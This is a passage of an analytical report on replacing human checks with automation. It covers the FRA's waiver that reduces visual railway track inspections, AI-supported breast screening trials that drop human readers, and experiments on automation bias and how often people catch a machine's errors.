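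Even severe defects therefore go to a reviewer before trains have to slow down. The FRA could instead have required railroads to slow trains as soon as the machine recorded a severe exception, and let the reviewer lift the restriction afterwards. Methane monitors on coal-cutting machines work like this. False alarms would make this approach more expensive. Railroad officials said that inspectors could not find 33% of CSX's automated defects when they went to check. At that rate, there would have been only about 20 needless restrictions in April, but raw exceptions would cause more, because reviewers had presumably already thrown out the obvious errors.

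Some of that 33% may have been real defects. A loose rail can spread under a train and spring back before an inspector arrives with a gauge. If a railroad cancels such a defect because the hand measurement looks normal, the cancellation is a false override.

Reviewing the data can reveal a faulty sensor, but not a cracked joint that no sensor was set up to detect. How many of those defects railways catch still depends on the weekly visual inspection.

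### Bringing back the old rule automatically

The waiver's main safeguard is a reversion rule. A railroad must keep geometry defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and severe ones at or below 0.1. The railroad calculates both rates by the Saturday after an automated run. If either is too high, it must return to the normal inspection frequency the following week and stay there until both rates are back within the limits.

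A railroad with five defects on a 250-mile line is exactly at the limit of 2.0 per 100 miles and keeps its waiver. A sixth defect raises the rate to 2.4, and the inspector goes back to two visits a week. The limit for severe defects is much lower, at 0.1 per 100 miles. One severe defect on 250 miles is a rate of 0.4, four times the limit, so a railroad has to test at least 1,000 miles to have one and still pass.

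This is a sensible tool for a regulator that is unsure whether relaxing a rule is safe. The stricter rule returns without a hearing or a new decision, whereas at Pike River someone had to choose to act on each bad reading. The tool also gives railroads a reason to fix their track, but the result depends heavily on how they do the calculation.

Railroads propose how to group their lines when calculating defect rates, so a bad line can pass if it is grouped with good ones. Suppose nine 250-mile lines have three defects each and a tenth has 20. The tenth has 8 defects per 100 miles, but the group has 47 in 2,500 miles, or 1.88 per 100, so all ten lines pass. CSX put 40 subdivisions into a single group. One run over all its waiver track could find 90 defects, four of them severe, without triggering reversion. Reversion would, however, bring back twice-weekly inspections on all of that track at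 once.

Testing more often also lowers the rate, because new defects are divided by more test miles. McBeth reported that as BNSF's annual test miles in North Dakota rose from 9,380 to 23,212, defects fell from 12.33 to 2.32 per 100 miles. That works out to about 1,160 defects at the start and 540 at the end, so the track probably improved. But even if the number of defects had stayed the same, the extra testing would have cut the rate to about 5.0 per 100 miles. The FRA may be content with this incentive to test more, since more runs find defects sooner.

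The FRA's letter forbids railroads from imposing a speed restriction just before the geometry car arrives and lifting it afterwards without doing any repairs. Slower track has looser geometry limits, so a temporary restriction could let track pass that would fail at its usual speed.

More basically, the trigger covers only what the machine measures. If weekly inspections miss more cracked joints, the geometry rates will not change and the railroad will keep its waiver. The FRA can pause the waiver after derailments, or if its own inspectors' findings differ greatly from the railroad's, but this is not automatic. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a metric for the number of defects found by visual inspection. The national waiver requires railroads to report those defects but does not make them a trigger. A limit on non-geometry defects per visit would address this problem more directly.

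### Freed time or lost familiarity

Railroads say the waiver will let inspectors focus where they are most useful, such as on switches, which the machine cannot judge. Norfolk Southern says that during its 18-month test, track conditions that the automated system could not detect also improved, because inspectors had more time for them. This is the focus mechanism from the O-ring model. The industry also expects fewer injuries, since fewer people will be on the track, and earlier repairs, since managers can watch a slow change in gauge before it becomes a defect.

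The waiver does not require railroads to use the saved hours for inspection, and the union expects job cuts. The FRA invited railroads to collect data on earlier detection, injuries and efficiency, but CSX declined.

BMWED supports automated measurement as an addition to the old schedule. Its president, Tony Cardwell, calls the technology "a glorified tape measure". The union says 74% of track defects are of kinds that only a person can detect. It also argues that inspectors can recognise combinations of small faults that might derail a train, and that frequent visits make them familiar enough with their territory to notice something is wrong before they know what it is. This is plausible, but neither side has measured how quickly familiarity fades when visits drop from two a week to one.

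In BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), Cardwell also argues that automated measurement moves real authority away from the person who has seen the track. An inspector on the ground weighs the weather, the traffic and the history of the spot before deciding what needs attention first. When the defects arrive as a computer report, managers and engineers in an office set the priorities. They may have a better view of the whole network, but they also feel the cost of a delayed train more directly.

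### The first figures

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF started using it in the southern part of its network on 5 April. CSX gave notice that it would start on 1 July on some of its busiest lines, including much of the East Coast corridor. BNSF scheduled its northern lines for 5 July, and Norfolk Southern followed in August. The union estimated that the waiver covered nearly a third of the large railroads' track miles from July.

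BMWED has published summaries of the data that railroads sent to the FRA. The table uses the figures the railroads supplied when they gave notice, so it mostly describes track before the change.

| Defects | BNSF | Union Pacific | CSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, found by inspectors | 7,142 | 645 | 252 |
| Geometry only, found by inspectors | 156 | 16 | 0 |
| Found by automated systems | 719 | 35 | 60 |

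Both sides can cite these figures. BNSF's inspectors found ten times as many defects overall as its machines, but the machines found almost five times as many geometry defects. About 98% of the defects that inspectors found at BNSF and Union Pacific were unrelated to geometry, so there is little overlap between what the two methods find. BNSF's inspectors also found at least 42 severe geometry defects while its machines found only 10, which is awkward for the railroads because the 2017 study suggests that machines should do better on severe geometry defects.

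According to Cardwell's letter, people found about 3,573 defects in the first month under the waiver and machines found 454. The figures on the union's web page for BNSF's southern lines and Union Pacific add up to only 3,170 and 247. People found many more by either count, but that does not show that halving their visits is dangerous. The totals count a missing fastener the same as a dangerously wide gauge, and they do not show how long each defect had been there.

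BMWED also reports that some inspectors found defects after a machine had passed over the same track. The machine may have missed them, they may be a kind it cannot detect, or they may have formed after it passed. It is more worrying that BNSF reported over 1,000 untested miles and Union Pacific over 100, because the railroads are supposed to run the machines monthly in exchange for fewer visual inspections.

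Three of Union Pacific's ten groups exceeded the limit for severe defects in the first month. The groups average about 220 miles of track, so with one run a month, a single severe defect would put an average group over the limit. Under the reversion rule, those three groups should have gone back to two visual inspections a week. If they did, the safeguard worked as intended, although the union presents the figures as a warning sign.

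BNSF's staggered start could provide better evidence than any of these totals, because from April to July its southern lines had the waiver and its northern lines did not. Comparing the change in non-geometry defects on the two sets of lines, allowing for weather and traffic, would come close to the comparison that the FRA and the court agreed was right.

### Derailments and Congress

Union Pacific reported three derailments on its waiver territory in little more than a month. Without knowing their causes or how many derailments are usual on those lines, we can conclude little about the waiver. The waiver has been more disputed around Altoona, Pennsylvania, where Norfolk Southern trains derailed four times in 2026 just west of the city. Two of those derailments, on 11 August and 23 October, came after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk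 Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement. If so, fewer inspections cannot have caused either derailment. Nor can Norfolk Southern count that track as evidence that it is safe to inspect less, and the FRA makes the same point in its letter about any railroad that keeps its old schedule.

The union has asked Congress to require twice-weekly inspections. On 21 May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 35 to 31 for an amendment by Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, to a large surface transport bill (Roll Call, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, had urged the FRA to grant the waiver and argued during the debate that automated inspection catches problems "invisible to the naked eye".

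*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require two visual inspections a week on main lines in the middle speed class and above, along with regular geometry runs. Railroads would have to act on any defect immediately, however they found it, which would close the gap left by the 24-hour limit. The amendment would also forbid waivers for alternative inspection methods that miss any unsafe condition the FRA recognises. No single method could meet that standard, including visual inspection, since an inspector in a truck cannot see a gauge error of a tenth of an inch.

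The committee approved the whole bill by 62 votes to 2. In late May, the lawyers Hettinger, Peters and colleagues (2026) thought the full House might vote on it as early as June or July, but the Senate committees had not yet released their text. The amendment had not replaced the waiver by the end of October, when Norfolk Southern still described its inspections near Altoona as voluntary. The waiver runs until December 2030, and the FRA intends to use the first year's results to decide whether railroads may cut visual inspections further.

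## Breast screening: replacing one of two human readers

On American railways, machines and inspectors mostly find different defects. In breast screening, software and radiologists search the same X-ray images for the same cancers, so it is easier to see how software could replace a radiologist.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, usually every two years. In Europe, as MedTech Dive notes, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. If either sees something suspicious, they typically discuss the case, and if doubts remain they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Most women recalled do not have cancer.

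An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some of these cancers on the earlier images, while others grew later. The interval cancer rate is a good measure of what people and software together miss, but it takes about two years to collect.

Vara, a Berlin company that sells image-reading software, says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The second reader therefore spends nearly all their time agreeing that nothing is wrong.

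### Whose name is on the result

United States federal rules (21 CFR 900.12) require one reader, an "interpreting physician", for every mammogram. The written report must give that physician's name and an overall assessment of the findings. To stay qualified, the physician must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years.

Germany's radiation-protection ordinance on breast screening, the *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018) of the Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit, allows screening only if two qualified people read the images independently. The Federal Joint Committee, which decides what German public health insurance covers, also requires in its screening guideline that both readers be doctors and not know each other's findings (G-BA (2026)). Each must normally read the images of at least 5,000 women a year, about ten times the American minimum.

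If the two readers disagree, they meet with the programme physician, who is responsible for the final assessment. The physician is also responsible for the result a woman receives when both readers saw nothing wrong, even though the physician may never have looked at her images.

Germany would have to change its law before a screening programme could drop one of its two readers, but a radiologist would still give a finding for every woman. In an American clinic, where only one person reads each mammogram, dropping that reader would leave nobody to name on the report.

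### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on dropping one human reader comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening with a program called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

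The Transpara program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) later reported the interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

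| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Human readings per 1,000 women** | **1,155** | **2,075** |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 (14.6 per 1,000) | 765 (14.5 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
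| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Dividing the readings by the number of women gives 1,155 readings per 1,000 women with software and 2,075 without, or 44% fewer with software. The rate without software is more than two per woman, presumably because radiologists read some doubtful cases again.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. But the difference could easily be due to chance, so a press release published by ecancer overstated the result with its claim that the software "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

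Radiologists with software found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be tumours that standard screening would have caught at the following round, so the women gained earlier treatment. Others may never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were *in situ*, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of that kind never do. Finding harmless cancers also raises the share of cancers found at screening, so the rise in that share from 73.8% to 80.5% does not distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the two groups at their next screening round would help, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

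MASAI gave radiologists software support and removed most of the second readings at the same time. It shows that this combination works at least as well as double reading, but not what a second reader would have added to the software. A third group, with software and two readers for everyone, would have measured that. The evidence for the railway waiver has the same gap.

The second reader might still have found some cancers. When *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the same version of Transpara to Norwegian mammograms, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10. About one in eight scored lower and would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. A newer version gave 93.5% of these cancers the top score, leaving fewer for a second reader to catch. But it did not give the top score to more of the interval cancers, over half of which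 scored below 10 with both versions.

### The German study and its self-selected readers

PRAIM, a much larger study in Germany, kept both human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software.

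The software helped by tagging more than half of the examinations as normal. It also showed a "safety net" warning when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist then looked again and either changed the assessment or kept it. Showing the warning only after the first judgment gives the radiologist less chance to rely on the software.

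Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists received 2,233 safety-net warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings they rejected also pointed to cancers.

After statistical adjustment, screening with software detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). More than half of the extra cancers were *in situ*, so the worry about detecting harmless cancers applies here too.

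The adjustment matters because many radiologists used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged normal and their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked some useful features. The two groups therefore contained different kinds of cases. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. Adjusting for who read each image and whether the software had tagged it normal more than doubled the gap in cancers and reversed the gap in recalls.

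Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they discovered the problem, and their checks found no sign of remaining bias. The correction may well be right, but the result depends on a statistical model in a way that a randomised trial's does not. Vara also funded the study and employs some of its authors.

### Images that no person reads

PRAIM also gives an idea of what radiologists add when they read examinations that software tags as normal. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women examined, and 20 of those recalled had cancer.

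In the net-value formula, these are 20 misses caught and 1,885 false overrides, or 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with about six in the AI group as a whole. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal. If both readers took that long, they spent nearly 170 hours reading these examinations for each cancer found, compared with a little over four hours across all examinations in the group. A programme short of radiologists could therefore find more cancers by using the hours spent on examinations tagged normal to screen more women.

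The study modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without software, recalls would have been 15% lower, and human readings would have fallen by 56.7%.

The figure of 20 may understate how many cancers an attentive reader would find. When both radiologists read without Vara's viewer, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the software tagged normal, nearly twice the rate when the viewer was used. Seeing the word "normal" may have made readers less careful, a problem that laboratory experiments have examined directly. But both counts are small, and some radiologists may have switched programs because they had already noticed something odd.

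OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two methods to the images of each of 31,301 women. The first was ordinary double reading. In the second, the Transpara software cleared examinations that scored 1 to 7 with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. MASAI had used the same version of Transpara but kept one radiologist for the low scores.

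| | Double reading | Software clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this method found | 24 | 54 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software cleared 19,917 examinations, including 11 with cancers that the ordinary readers found. Those readers made about 3,600 readings of cleared images for each of these cancers, compared with about 320 per cancer overall. Radiologists with the software's support read the examinations containing the other 13 cancers that only double reading found, but did not recall the women.

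The recall rate was higher and did not meet the trial's requirement that it be no more than 5% worse. Nearly all the increase came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Recalls and detection hardly changed in tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, although 9 of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations. The trial also could not compare interval cancers, because every woman's images were read using both reading methods. The count of 11 therefore excludes any cancers that the software cleared and both ordinary readers missed.

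### An approval that most programmes cannot use yet

In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. It was the first such approval anywhere, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist must still read all the remaining examinations. A year earlier, Vara had obtained a certificate for a smaller step, using its software as an independent second reader.

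The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, tested software alongside two human readers, not on its own. The modelled result is encouraging, but it is based on the assumption that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did before. They might read differently if they saw only images the software could not clear.

Vara says the approval rested on a monitoring system as well as on the software's accuracy. The system tracks equipment changes, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the numbers move outside set limits. It resembles the reversion rule for American railroads and has a similar weakness. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 13 cancers. If the software began clearing a fifth of those cancers by mistake, the site would find about 10 a month, which also happens by chance.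 The fall would take around eight months of data to stand out clearly, and interval cancers would confirm it even later.

Faults that affect many images should show up much sooner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography software ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, its scores differed enough from those in earlier tests that it needed new thresholds.

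A European certificate lets a company sell a product, but each country decides whether its screening programme may use it. In Germany, the 2026 text of the G-BA guideline still requires two doctors for every examination, so neither of Vara's new certificates allows the national programme to use fewer human readers. But outside screening, Germany's QuaMaDi programme for women who need a diagnostic mammogram has allowed software to do the second reading since July 2025 (AOK (2025)).

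Professional opinion mostly supports replacing the second reader but not the first. According to the German clinical guideline, quoted by DocCheck, software could take over part of double reading with results at least as good. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thought MASAI had confirmed a future role for software-supported reading. Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, said the analysis did not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every image, but might justify using software to relieve them (AJMC's *Change is Coming*).

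*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in September 2026, also concluded that nobody had produced the evidence needed for autonomous replacement. One reason it gave was that no trial had reported interval cancer results, but MASAI had published its results that January. The objection still holds for images that no person reads, because neither PRAIM nor the Córdoba trial has reported interval cancer results for them.

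Britain is gathering more evidence before deciding whether to replace the second reader. A trial enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can do that job (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

If the law changed, Germany's requirement that radiologists read for at least 5,000 women a year would create a further problem. A radiologist who reads for 8,000 women a year would read for only about 3,500 if software cleared 56.7% of them, and would no longer qualify. The programme would have to lower the minimum or use fewer radiologists. Lowering the minimum might be reasonable, since the remaining images would be the harder ones, but the rule exists because regular practice keeps readers competent. Using fewer radiologists would leave fewer places for newcomers to learn.

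### A decade of demand for radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. But in 2025, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, 4% more than in 2024, according to Deena Mousa's essay that year in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%.

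The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses a lot of image-reading software, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a 29% shortfall of radiologists in 2024. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) described American radiologists as swamped, with more complex scans and longer waits for results.

The law explains part of this. However good the software becomes, at least one person must read each mammogram in the United States, and at least two must in Germany. But these rules are older than the current software, so they may have kept demand for radiologists from falling, but they wouldn't explain a rise. They also cover only mammograms, which are a small part of most radiologists' work.

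More of the growth seems to come from demand for scans. Germany began regularly inviting women in their early seventies for screening in January 2025, and in March 2026 it changed its radiation rules to let women aged 45 to 49 join too. The DVTA (2025), a German association of medical technologists, expects the younger group to add about 600,000 examinations a year. Two readers per examination would make 1.2 million readings, enough to keep 240 radiologists at the legal minimum of 5,000 a year. At MASAI's rate of 1,155 readings per 1,000 women, the same examinations would be enough for about 140 radiologists.

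G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Einleitung des Bewertungsverfahrens* (2026) attributes the wider age range to European guidelines on who benefits from screening, not to lower reading costs. The expansion therefore doesn't clearly support the view of some economists that cheaper prediction increases demand for judgment. Software may still make the expansion easier to staff. With the reduction in human readings found in MASAI, a programme could screen 80% more women with the same number of human readings.

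Radiologists' other duties also protect their jobs. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halved the time they spent on interpretation, it would free 18% of their total time, which a 22% increase in total work would fill. Software can also create work. In Córdoba, it saved about 40,000 readings but led to roughly 220 more recalls. At 39 seconds a reading, it saved about 430 hours, which the extra recalls would have used up if each had taken a radiologist two hours.

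Blackstone, a physician, reports that two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania want software to do their paperwork and leave the images to people. They have founded a company to provide such software, so they have a financial interest in this view. Blackstone replies that "paperwork never missed a cancer". That is fair, but radiologists can use the time they save on paperwork to read images, as in the O-ring example.

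These figures can't show what radiologists would have earned without the software. They also come from a decade when software was almost always used alongside a radiologist, so they are weak evidence of what happens to pay when it replaces one. Sweden may provide the first real test. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started to introduce software-supported screening, although breast radiologists remain scarce. If pay and training places for Swedish breast radiologists start to fall behind those for radiologists who read other scans, that would be the first good sign that software has made a human reader cheaper.

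## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Screening trials measure how well radiologists and software perform together. Determining how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught is much harder, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Experimenters therefore use cases whose correct answers they already know, and deliberately show participants a wrong machine output for some of them. The catch rate is how often participants still get the right answer on those cases. On the remaining cases, experimenters can count false overrides, where participants reject a correct output.

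### A simulated flight with twelve planted errors

In an early experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

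Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

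Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, a catch rate of 59%. Students without it, who knew they had to watch for themselves, missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, a catch rate of 97%. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen. They often failed to check the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

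The aid nevertheless improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Students with the aid got 11 more right on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If errors on those 12 events had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as errors on the rest, the students would have been better off without the aid.

### When errors are rare

People also pay less attention when a machine seldom fails. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor such systems get worse at it the longer they watch. They also describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters who had the better AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

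A reader's catch rate is therefore not fixed. A more accurate machine leaves fewer misses to find, but the reader may also catch a smaller share of them.

Experimenters can hardly test whether people catch a machine's errors at realistic error rates. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 readings, a participant would have to review 50,000 readings to encounter 50 errors. Most experiments therefore plant errors in a tenth or more of the cases, which probably makes people more alert than they would be at work. On the other hand, a student in a laboratory has less reason to be careful than an examiner whose colleagues are about to go underground.

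### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was malfunctioning. The researchers call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw a graph of each, and classified it as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

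The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand. The AI was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired the sounds with graphs from different recordings, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, and many expect it to reduce automation bias because people have already examined the evidence when they see the machine's answer.

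In the first block, participants were right 81.5% of the time, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every AI recommendation. The AI made only one error in that block, so participants must have overturned between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught the error.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants caught its errors 58.3% of the time by answering correctly. A coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. In the two middle blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than participants working alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight succeeds if the person and machine together beat the machine, or at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants working with the AI did not beat it while it was good, and they did worse than people working alone once it deteriorated.

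Participants who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the sounds were not getting harder, and the mismatched graphs cannot explain much of the drop. They often had the right answer and gave it up when the AI disagreed. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that 12.5-point gap is about seven points, so it is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block very unlikely.

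The participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, though Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

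Real machines rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. However, a doctor with a patient in the room has other evidence to check the AI against. Participants' experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 of them were experienced physicians, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Older evidence on catch rates and combined accuracy

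Experience did matter in a mammography experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right.

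| Experiment | Readers | Planted errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, no announcement | Students | 6 in 100 | 59% |
| Simulated flight, wrong instruction | Students | 6 in 100 | 35% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | 20% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | 25% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | 46% |
| Heart sounds, last block | Physicians and final-year students | 10 in 10 | 58% |

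The invented site in the net-value example had a catch rate of 50%, which now looks a little high. The rows are not strictly comparable, because guessing gets half of the heart sounds right but far fewer mammogram ratings. Dratsch and colleagues also had no group that read the same images without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been hard to rate anyway. A radiologist who rejected the AI's rating but chose another wrong one still counted as missing the error.

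*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to test whether people improve a machine's results overall. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

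The outcome depended mainly on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and others, who gave people equally accurate AI support for different tasks.

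| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. Overruling it usefully gets harder as the machine becomes more accurate. If all errors are equally harmful, as most of these experiments assume, a person who catches half of a machine's errors improves on a 90% accurate machine only if they overturn fewer than 5.6% of its correct outputs. For a 99% accurate machine, the limit is about 0.5%. The limit is higher when a miss does far more harm than a needless stop.

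The 106 experiments varied greatly, and most used simple classifiers that are now out of date, so the average result is a poor prediction for any particular new system. The effect of relative ability, however, has a clear explanation and has continued to appear since.

### Newer systems

Large language models have widened the gap between what the machine can do and what people achieve with it. The first well-known example was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases and compared its results with those of the 2024 trial and a later one by Everett and colleagues.

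| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Even with the AI's help, the doctors scored lower than the AI in every trial. In the kidney trial, they rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestions, so automation bias explains little of the shortfall. The shortfall came mostly from doctors not adopting a correct diagnosis that the AI had offered. For a safety regulator, this is the same false-override problem, and a reader who is simply more sceptical would make it worse.

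All three trials used written cases, in which somebody had already gathered the relevant facts, so their results are a weak guide to work where the hard part is noticing that a sensor is in the wrong place.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with medical images. Five cardiologists were given 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases. With its help, the cardiologists agreed with each other more, worked faster and improved their referrals for further tests, but they did not get better at diagnosing the condition. The research team included staff of Echo IQ, an AI company with an interest in a better result.

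Automation bias also persists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI, including ten scans on which the AI raised a false alarm. The three least experienced readers rated those ten scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience protected these readers more fully than it had protected the mammographers, but three people are too few to settle how much experience helps.

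Physicians trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. NEJM Clinician reports that all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that about 70% used the tool. Physicians whose ChatGPT answers contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored about 14 points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced it.

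### Does accountability make people check?

Laws that name an accountable person rest partly on the idea that people read more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again using students and a simulated flight with an unreliable aid. The researchers told some students in advance that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which aspects of it they had to justify.

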